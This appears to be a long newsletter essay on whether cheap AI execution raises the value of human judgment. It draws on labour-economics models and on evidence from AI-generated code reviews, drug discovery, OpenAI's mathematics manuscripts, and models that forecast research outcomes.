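*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the newsletter aleximas, gives the example of a task that costs a firm $10 million to automate. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to employ her, but if it is her last task, the firm saves her whole wage and so has a much stronger reason to invest. Jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul trucking, may therefore be at more risk than consulting, even though AI can already do more of a consultant's tasks. A reader objected that this should worry consultants too, because they would become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

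The example supports the reader's worry, although the fall is less sudden. Once machines do two of the three tasks, keeping the pharmacist adds

6m² − m³ = m²(6 − m)

to output. This rises from 16 at m = 2 to a peak of 32 at m = 4, then falls to 25 at m = 5 and to nothing at m = 6, when the machine does the last task as well as she can in a full day. Rising pay for judgment is therefore compatible with judgment later losing its value, and a worker could not tell from her pay alone how close that point was.

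### Checking only the end of a chain

In the O-ring model, a machine either does a task or leaves it to a person. Demirer and colleagues add the time people spend checking the machine's work. They treat work as a sequence of steps, each of which a person can do by hand or give to AI. If AI does a single step, a person checks the result, and the AI tries again until it is right. When each attempt succeeds with probability q and takes time t to check, the person spends t/q on checking on average.

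AI can also do several steps in a row, with a person checking only the last one. Demirer and colleagues call this an AI chain. A data scientist might define the business question, let AI find the data, analyse them and draft a report, then check only the report before presenting it. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so the expected checking time is the time to check the last step once, divided by the product of the steps' chances of success.

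Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, in arbitrary units of time.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Average time with AI alone on this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do steps 1 and 2 and AI should do step 3, for a total of 35.4 units. But if AI does all three as a chain, the total is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The chain needs almost four attempts on average, but each takes only 4 units to check. AI therefore does step 2, even though it fails at it 70% of the time and a person could do it in half the time. So firms may give AI some steps that people do better. For example, if choosing which patients to exclude from an analysis takes good judgment but comes between two steps that AI does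 well, a firm may leave the choice to AI and check only the final report.

This arrangement relies on the final check to catch mistakes from every earlier step. Suppose instead that the person checking misses one bad result in ten. Out of 1,000 attempts at the chain, about 257 are right and 743 are wrong, and 74 of the wrong ones get through, so more than a fifth of the accepted results are wrong. If AI does only step 3, and the earlier steps are right, 900 of 1,000 attempts are good and 10 bad ones get through, so only about 1% of the accepted results are wrong. Long chains of unreliable steps make a careful final check far more valuable, but also more difficult, because a report can read well even if an early step excluded the wrong patients. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that a longer chain could take longer to check, and say that chains would still save time if the extra checking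 were small enough.

The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues describe four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the firm does best without AI. If the two steps AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both and a person checks once. Judgment that comes up every few minutes may therefore protect the routine work around it from automation, while judgment concentrated at the start and end of a project protects very little.

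To test these ideas, Demirer and colleagues combined the O*NET list of job tasks with records of what people use Claude for. O*NET does not give the order of the tasks, so they had a language model suggest one. They also used 525 groups of business processes for which practitioners had recorded the order. In both datasets, the tasks people gave to AI were next to each other more often than expected by chance, but long chains are still rare. The average run of AI tasks in the O*NET data was only 1.45 tasks. Among similar tasks in different occupations, people were about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the task just before or after. People used AI for 13% of O*NET tasks overall, so this difference is not small. The prediction that scattered tasks reduce the use of AI held in the business processes, but in the O*NET data the effect was too small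 to distinguish from zero.

This evidence supports the claim that the use of AI for one task depends on the neighbouring tasks, but it doesn't show that people check only at the end. Demirer and colleagues don't separate tasks people handed over completely from tasks they did with AI, so a run of three AI tasks could include three separate checks. Neighbouring tasks may also suit AI for the same reason, such as both involving writing. Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

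Their model also implies that workers can earn less when AI leaves them only the checking. In the long run, a job's wage depends on the skills that the worker still needs, and a chain requires only the skill to check its last step. Suppose that $90 of the pharmacist's $150 hourly wage pays for her ability to write dose rules, and $60 for her ability to judge the results. If AI writes the rules in a chain that ends with her check, her wage falls to $60 an hour, even though her check is now the only thing that stops a bad dose from reaching a patient. She would keep her old wage only if judging the results required knowing how to write the rules. That may well be true of dosing, but the model treats the skills as separate for simplicity.

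### Removing the expert or the inexpert tasks

Computers have already changed many jobs in this way. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Both did a lot of routine work in 1980, such as recording transactions or computing prices, and software took over much of it. By 2018, accounting clerks' hourly pay had risen 39% after inflation, and their number had fallen 32%. Inventory clerks' pay had fallen 13%, and their number had grown 175%.

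Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that remained in each job. Once routine bookkeeping, the easy part of an accounting clerk's work, was automated, the job consisted mostly of solving problems that require training. Fewer people could do it, so those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, the routine calculations were the difficult part. Without them, the job was mostly counting and stocking shelves, which almost anybody can do, so many more people entered the occupation and pay fell. The explanation assumes that each worker has to do all the tasks that machines don't, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter the occupation.

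To test this in 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson measured how much expertise each task requires from the words in its description, counting a task as expert if the words were rare and belonged to a particular field. They then compared official lists of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 to see which had disappeared and which were new. *Beyond Job Displacement* reports that when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18% and its employment fell. Occupations that gained tasks, by contrast, gained both pay and workers.

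These results are good evidence that automation can raise the pay of people who do the remaining work. But expertise is not the same as judgment. "Decide which patients should get the drug" contains no rare words, so a measure based on vocabulary could count it as inexpert. Checkable work can also take a lot of expertise, as computing a dose did before there was software for it. If AI takes over the checkable part of a job, and that part was the one that required years of training, the remaining workers could end up like the inventory clerks, making decisions that many other people could make just as well.

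The same task can also be expert work in one job and inexpert work in another. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but one of the main skills of an editorial assistant, so software that proofreads helps the professor and threatens the assistant. This makes it hard to use a list of checkable tasks to predict who will gain.

For both kinds of clerk, the change in value depends on whether it is measured by hourly pay or total wages. Multiplying pay by the number of workers gives a rough wage bill for each occupation, assuming hours per worker did not change. The wage bill fell by about 5% for accounting clerks and more than doubled for inventory clerks. The accounting clerks' remaining expertise became more valuable per hour, but employers spent slightly less on it in total.

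Employers can also change which tasks make up a job. Autor and Thompson take that combination as given, whereas *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models how employers choose it. In this model, too, the wage depends on the most expert task in the job. A machine that connects to the rest of the work in a standard way tends to split a job in two, while one that only somebody familiar with the work can operate tends to broaden the job. In the second case, a senior pharmacist might run the software herself and take over the tasks of a junior, whose job would disappear.

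### From more valuable to better paid

Judgment commands high pay only if few people can supply it. A crossing guard and an air traffic controller both decide when it is safe for others to move, and a mistake by either can kill. In *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, Autor and Thompson (2024) contrast the two jobs' median earnings, which are $36,370 a year for the crossing guard and $137,380 for the controller. Many people could make the crossing guard's decisions after a short training.

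Cheap execution may also increase the supply of judgment. Before AI could write code, a nurse who knew which doses were dangerous needed a programmer to make a dose program. Now she can describe what she wants and compete with people who know both medicine and programming. Many people with sound judgment may have been kept out of well-paid work only because they couldn't write code or draft a contract. As they enter, J rises along with E, and pay for judgment rises less than it otherwise would. If models learn judgment, they will add to the supply too.

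The formula for pay also assumed that employers compete for workers. If the pharmacist's hospital is the only one within reach, it can keep most of the extra value she produces after automation. A worker whose judgment depends on knowing one employer's patients or customers is in a similar position even in a large city, although the employer would also find her hard to replace.

Competition among sellers can instead pass the gains to customers. In the dose program example, AI cuts the wage bill by $43,200, or about 55%. If several firms sell such programs and all have the same AI tools, they will have to lower their prices by about the same amount. The hospitals then keep the saving, and none of it goes to the pharmacist.

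She would then earn more only if hospitals ordered more programs. Each program still takes 200 hours of her time, so any increase in orders raises demand for people like her. But each program now takes 80 hours of coding instead of 800, so a price cut of about 55% would have to increase orders tenfold to keep all the programmers employed. Cheap execution can therefore help people who supply judgment even when many others lose their jobs, as long as AI doesn't reduce the hours of judgment per program as much as it reduces the hours of coding.

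How much orders rise when the price falls depends on the product. aleximas describes a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten and customers still want only ten a day in total, the firm needs one worker. If the lower price leads customers to buy several hundred a day, the firm has to hire more. Autor and Thompson assume in their model that demand responds strongly to price, but they concede that the number of accounting clerks might have fallen because firms already had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

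People whose judgment is no longer in demand for one product can sometimes use it on another. Once every hospital has a good dose program, a pharmacist who is excellent at specifying such programs will need to be good at deciding something else. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced after 1970, and new work tends to pay more because it requires new and scarce expertise. But new jobs do not always go to the people who lost the old ones.

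## What happened where execution became cheap

Execution has become much cheaper in software, early-stage drug discovery and mathematics. If judgment is the scarce input, a large increase in execution should produce only a small increase in the results people want. That is roughly what happened, but a shortage of reviewers, slow clinical trials or badly written papers could have had the same effect, so these rival explanations matter as much as the totals. Aidan Toner-Rodgers's 2024 paper on AI in a materials laboratory, often cited to show that AI makes judgment more valuable, is not usable evidence, because MIT disowned it in 2025 and said it had no confidence in the data.

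### More code for each reviewer

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

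AI probably did not cause the whole increase. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

Reviewing did not keep pace with writing.

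| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests (before = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review (before = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number with a written comment still rose by about two thirds (0.21 × 3.1/0.39 ≈ 1.67). People did more careful reviewing in total, but the amount of code to review grew much faster. Reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without a comment both before and after, so the number of these approvals roughly tripled.

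He and colleagues conclude that human attention and judgment become the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to produce. Their data support this better for attention than for judgment. The company sent most of the extra review work to machines instead of hiring reviewers in proportion, yet neither the share of changes that developers later reversed nor the rate of follow-up fixes rose. Perhaps much of the earlier reviewing had added little, in which case the company was never very short of it. Alternatively, the damage may not have appeared yet, and He and colleagues could not measure defects, outages or how hard the new code will be to maintain.

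If AI mostly complements judgment, experienced engineers might also gain the most from it. Output rose by 27% among engineers in the lowest tier and by about 40% in the senior tiers, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Managers' output rose by 86%. They may have known what they wanted built and lacked only the time, but many had written little code before, so a few extra changes would have been a large percentage increase. These figures are counts of pull requests, so they don't show whether experienced people made more useful changes.

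The age of the code made a clearer difference. Output rose by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the true effect could be zero. Old code often has hidden dependencies that make it hard to change safely, which limits execution however good anyone's judgment is.

Human review also became thinner elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Their human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI, as one would expect if reviewers had to spread limited attention over more code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone except the contributor.

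### More code than new users

None of this measures whether the extra code was worth having. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared several generations of AI coding tools and found that they raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

Brooks's arithmetic gives a rough idea of what could explain the first gap. Suppose that coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and every other step in a release takes as long as before. If coding was originally a fraction c of the work, output rises by a factor of

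1/(1 − c + c/2.8).

This equals 1.3 when c is about 0.36, so the figures are consistent with coding making up a little over a third of the work of a release. The calculation is crude, because 180% is the top of a range and AI tools can increase activity without producing more working software. The other 64% would include not only deciding what to build but also testing, packaging and waiting for colleagues.

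The flat downloads are harder to interpret. Developers may have used their new capacity to build things nobody wanted, but there are other possible explanations. People have limited time to use software, so total downloads might not rise even if every developer released 30% more. An improved version of a popular program can benefit its existing users without attracting new ones, and programs that people write for their own use don't appear in download counts. Judgment could even have been highly rewarded while the total stayed flat, if developers with good taste took users from the others. To find out, a researcher would have to look at how individual developers' downloads changed.

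### Rewriting a program that already worked

One large piece of AI-written code reached users quickly, and an existing program already determined nearly everything it should do. Bun runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used an unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the rewrite. He therefore has an interest in presenting it as a success.

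Sumner said in a note reposted by bubbles.town that the new version passed Bun's existing tests on every platform and kept the same architecture and data structures. The old program served as the specification, much as an existing program would in the replication training Mechanize proposes.

Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, has used the new version of Bun since June 2026. According to Sumner, Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise barely anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the number of a Bun version not yet on general release in his own copy of Claude Code, which is some independent evidence that it uses the new version. Willison also remarked that Sumner had been promising an account of the rewrite for much longer than the rewrite took.

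Sumner still had to decide that the rewrite was worth doing. He was tired of worrying about crashes, and Rust's compiler, the tool that turns code into a running program, catches many of the memory errors that cause them. He also decided to leave the architecture alone. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and so has an interest in defending it, recalls that Sumner used to rush into problems he was not yet equipped to solve, with mediocre results. If Kelley is right, a translation that keeps the architecture also keeps some early mistakes, and comparing the new version with the old one would not reveal them.

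Bun therefore fits the view that specifying is the hard part, because once the specification existed, execution became cheap and the result shipped. But Bun is a single case, and it also had thorough tests, an owner that sells AI, and a first customer inside the same company. Those advantages would help many projects ship faster, even if they still had to decide what to build.

### Far fewer drugs per dollar

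Execution became cheap for drug companies decades before it did for software firms. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) estimated that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. The cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell about tenfold from the mid-1990s. Yet the number of new drugs reaching the market per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved roughly every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a total fall of about 80-fold. Scannell and colleagues called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards to contrast it with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip.

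They offered four main explanations, and only the last is about judgment:

- new drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good old ones, many of them cheap;
- regulators become more cautious after each safety scandal and seldom relax again;
- companies tended to add staff and money without much control over costs;
- companies overestimated how far laboratory biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances in patients.

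The cost of clinical trials is another reason cheap screening achieved so little. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) put the out-of-pocket cost of a new drug, including failures, at about $1.4 billion, of which $965 million went on testing in people. If all the earlier work had been free, each dollar would have produced only about 1.45 times as many drugs, unless the change also led to better candidates. Trials are a way of checking, so on this account verification is the expensive input.

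### A better test or more compounds

Better candidates would also reduce the cost of trials, because fewer would fail. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, compared how much a company gains by improving its laboratory tests with how much it gains by testing more compounds. In their model, every candidate has a true value in patients and scores on one or more tests, which predict that value more or less well. The company advances candidates whose scores are high enough, and the model gives the probability that the company's decision is right.

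A simplified version with a single test conveys the main result. Let x be a compound's score and y its true quality in patients, each in standard deviations from the average. The correlation between them, ρ, is the test's predictive validity. It is 1 if the test predicts the human response perfectly and 0 if the test is useless. If x and y follow the usual bell curve, compounds with score x have an average true quality of ρx. A company that tests N compounds and picks the one with the highest score can then expect a quality of

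ρ × m(N),

where m(N) is the average highest score among N compounds.

| Compounds tested | m(N) | Expected quality, ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 2.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.95 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

With 1,000 compounds, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as testing ten times as many, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 helps about as much as testing a thousand times as many. The multiple needed to match a given increase in ρ grows with the size of the library. A company that tests 100,000 compounds at ρ = 0.4 would need to test about 27 million, or 270 times as many, to match the gain from raising ρ to 0.5.

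This is because very high scores are rare, so each tenfold increase in N raises the top score only a little, while a better test multiplies the benefit of every score. When the test is poor, a bigger library also produces more compounds that score well by luck. In their own version, Scannell and Bosley likewise find that a change of 0.1 in validity can offset a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in the number of candidates. They add that many people in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 small or impossible to detect.

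This is probably the strongest case in the three fields for the value of judgment. Choosing which animal, cell culture or protein to test on requires deciding what predicts human response, usually before anyone has the results to settle it. A slightly better choice can be worth more than a vast amount of screening. But the model supports investing in checks just as much. Once a valid test exists, applying it is execution, and picking the compound with the highest score takes no judgment.

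Scannell and Bosley also propose that the tests in use have become less valid on average. Testing an antibiotic on bacteria in a dish predicts fairly well whether it will kill the same bacteria in a patient. A good test like this soon leads to good treatments, after which the disease attracts less research and companies concentrate on diseases with worse tests, such as Alzheimer's. This could explain why drugs became far more expensive to develop even as screening became far cheaper.

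Nobody measured the validity of tests in 1950 or 2010, so the model shows that a small decline could have offset the gains in screening, but not that there was one. Its numbers also assume a bell curve and a single correlation that holds from the worst compounds to the best. A test that is good at rejecting poisons but bad at ranking the remaining compounds would behave differently. Pammolli, Magazzini and Riccaboni (2011) found that companies had moved their research toward diseases where the risk of failure is high. This fits declining validity, but those diseases could also be harder to treat for reasons that no test would overcome.

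Later evidence gives the argument some support. Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials when human genetics linked their target to the disease. Morgan and colleagues (2018), who worked at AstraZeneca, reported that after the company began choosing projects more strictly, the share of its candidates that got through the last stage of trials rose from 4% to 19%. The increase is impressive, but it comes from a company's account of its own reform, and some recovery from an unusually bad period was likely anyway. Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Eroom's Law*, reported that the long decline in new drugs per dollar of research spending had stopped around 2010. They attributed part of the change to better information about the causes of disease, although companies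 had also moved toward rare diseases, where trials are often smaller.

### AI-designed drugs in patients

AI makes it cheaper to design molecules, and sometimes to propose which protein to target. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues counted the trial results up to the end of 2023 in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). In phase I trials, which mainly test safety in small groups, 21 of 24 molecules succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase II, which gives the first serious indication of whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate.

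For phase I, AI can learn from companies' extensive data on which molecules are absorbed well or poison the liver. Success in phase II depends more on choosing the right target, for which there are far fewer reliable answers to learn from. The pattern fits Scannell and Bosley's argument. But 4 phase II successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so AI could have improved phase II success a great deal without anyone being able to tell.

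Individual drugs since then have had mixed results. Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group (Xu et al., 2025). The result is encouraging, but each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the effect could easily shrink in a larger trial. In May 2025, Recursion, which uses AI to analyse images of cells, abandoned a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of a benefit.

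Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, had gone furthest by the end of 2025. Its developers designed it with both physical simulation and machine learning, so whether to call it AI-designed is debatable. Takeda announced in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two large phase III trials. Another company already sold a drug for the same target, so blocking that target was known to help patients. Much of the difficult judgment had come earlier, and computation improved the molecule.

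By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug that AI designed from scratch. This is weak evidence against today's systems, because the drugs now in late trials were designed with software that is many years old. Faster design also cannot shorten the trials themselves, in which doctors have to follow patients for months or years. Even if AI chose targets perfectly, companies would still have to run those trials to convince regulators.

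### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased AI model, with results on 372 groups of related problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chat service. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems, so fewer than one in ten led to a published group of results. The company also says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model.

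OpenAI supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers have to check the rest, at least for now. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

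Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only the errors found in the first days. Sutherland expects most of the papers to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

A Lean proof may not verify the argument in the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a Lean proof with its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper's argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result is probably true, but mathematicians who study the paper are not studying the proof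 that the computer checked.

Mathematicians agree much less about the importance of the results. In Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that one result, on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about the prime numbers), would have immediately earned a human the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought that the release began a new era. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would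 have thrown it away.

These verdicts concern different papers, so they can all be right. Kontorovich could judge the Riemann result quickly because mathematicians had spent more than a century establishing that the problem mattered. Nobody had done that work for the obscure problems. Some mathematicians suspect that the model also chose some of the questions, since those questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the model did choose them, choosing problems has become easy too, but somebody still has to find out which choices were good.

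A result's importance can also change quickly, because new claims arrive within weeks of each other. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites a Scientific American report of 20 November that an Anthropic mathematician claims to have proved the full Riemann hypothesis. If that proof holds, the weaker version follows from it, and the October result would matter mainly for its methods.

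### What mathematicians produce besides proofs

William Thurston, a Fields medallist, anticipated much of this dispute in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He argued that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to do so. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map, many mathematicians were dissatisfied. Thurston thought that few doubted the theorem. They wanted to understand why it was true, which a long computer calculation could not show them.

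Thurston also described what happened when he proved theorems faster than others could absorb them. In the 1970s he solved many of the main problems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years most people had left the field, and some were warning students to avoid it because Thurston was finishing it off. He believed plenty of good problems remained. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas and left more of the theorems to others, and that field grew.

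OpenAI's release could have the same effect on many subjects at once. Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, reports that Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, thinks people cannot explore a problem as richly once they know a solution exists, just as they cannot forget the ending of a film. A young researcher may not know whether to keep working on a problem that has an unreviewed solution. After the Navier-Stokes result, more than twenty Fields medallists had already signed a declaration against solutions that come without human understanding. Their personal interest in how people do mathematics doesn't make their concern wrong.

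On 27 September GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI has released, found the first proof of a conjecture. Constantin Kogler, a young researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, spent ten days with a colleague understanding and rewriting the proof. Then he saw that OpenAI had published its own proof. He posted his paper four hours later and says it is much better than OpenAI's. Mathematicians give credit mainly to whoever publishes first, so they may not reward Kogler for his explanation even if it is the more useful contribution.

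Thurston's argument does not apply to everyone who uses mathematics. In late October OpenAI announced a faster algorithm for a large class of logical puzzles, which would disprove a conjecture that researchers had relied on since 1999. An engineer can benefit from an algorithm without understanding why it works, as long as it is correct and fast enough to use. The value of understanding also does not prove that judgment is scarce. Some of the October papers are badly written, and OpenAI has promised better explanations and citations. If models learn to write clearly, that part of the shortage will turn out to have been a shortage of good execution.

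Even with better writing, people would still need to spend time reading. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the 372 groups of problems for new methods that others could reuse, and found eleven patterns that recur across them. This is close to the kind of progress Thurston had in mind, but Xie did not certify any of the proofs or establish that the methods were new. According to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, the Institute for Advanced Study's advisory group on mathematics and AI called the release the beginning, not the completion, of human understanding of the work.

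OpenAI turned to outside experts for two of its late-October results. Three specialists, two of whom helped formulate the 1999 conjecture, are examining the algorithm. Five physicists are deciding what to do with a 1,147-page proof about the theory behind particle physics, which OpenAI has not yet published. This is good evidence that making proofs easier to produce increases demand for expert judgment, at least when the claims are spectacular. It is less clear whether the experts will gain much from that demand. Inc. Russia reports that the specialists examining the algorithm have written an open letter to other researchers, asking, among other things, how to credit people who check and explain what AI has found.

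## Whether judgment can be learned or made checkable

The specialists examining OpenAI's algorithm would be less scarce if a model could learn their judgment or an easy check could replace it. These are different possibilities, though people often treat them as the same. A machine can learn to do something that is impractical to check. People can also check many things that nobody can prove.

### Learning, checking and proving

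A machine can learn a task if training makes it good at new cases. People can afford to check the task if finding out whether a particular result is right costs less than knowing is worth to them. They can certify the task if its result can come with a proof that a fixed procedure confirms.

| Task | Can a machine learn it? | Can people afford to check one result? | Can a proof certify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
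| Keeping vancomycin under a stated ceiling in a model of the body | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding the factors of a very large number | Not with any known method | Yes | Yes |
| Building the dose program's screens | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Predicting which of two research ideas will work better | To some extent | Seldom | No |

A model can learn from thousands of published comparisons to predict which of two training methods will give better results, because other researchers have already run those experiments. But to check a new prediction, someone has to try both methods, which the prediction was supposed to make unnecessary. Nobody knows how to prove in advance which method will do better.

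A user who lacks the resources to check a model's current answer can still test a sample of its past answers to learn how often it is right, but she won't know which of the untested answers are wrong. Tasks like this add to the measurability gap that worries Catalini and colleagues.

### Predicting which ideas will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn this kind of foresight. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety rules, to predict which idea had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. They also gave it a tool for searching older papers. On 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff, it was right 77% of the time, compared with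 about 52% before training.

Some of that gain may come from more consistent answers. Wen and colleagues asked every question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the model as wrong if its two answers disagreed. A model with a fair ability to judge the ideas could therefore score close to 50% if its answers often changed with the order.

They also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 of the pairs, with five judging each pair. The majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the experts' true rate could be from about 35% to 63%, and the system's from about 50% to 77%, so the system's lead is uncertain. The experts spent only nine minutes on each answer, much less time than most people would spend choosing their own next project, but they were judging topics they worked on and still did no better than chance.

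Published ideas might leave traces that help a model guess, so Wen and colleagues added 33 pairs built from unpublished projects. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

The model learned something that resembles taste, since it can tell better from worse without a stated rule. It reached 77% accuracy when trained on outcomes alone. When Wen and colleagues instead trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy was only 48%, perhaps because the reasoning it learned from was poor. A researcher who doubts a prediction from the more accurate version therefore has no argument to examine.

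The model might also have learned shortcuts, such as preferring complicated ideas. To look for these, Wen and colleagues had a language model propose ways favoured ideas might differ from the others, and kept 289 of its proposals. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when a shortcut pointed to the better idea and 68.5% when it did not. Shortcuts may explain part of its success, but probably not most of it. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to much smaller models, using 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public rankings.

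### Ideas before and after the experiment

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) found that experts' ratings of research ideas are a poor guide to how well the ideas turn out when carried out. If the ratings were reliable, experts could check ideas quickly by reading them, without running the experiments first. In an earlier study, experts rated ideas written by people and by an AI agent, and preferred the agent's. Si and colleagues then had 43 researchers each carry out one idea, assigned at random from topics they had chosen, with 19 ideas from people and 24 from the agent. The researchers each spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

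| Average score out of 10 | Before the experiment | After the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure used in both rounds. The AI ideas also had lower final scores, but in an analysis using one average score per idea, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the ideas of current systems.

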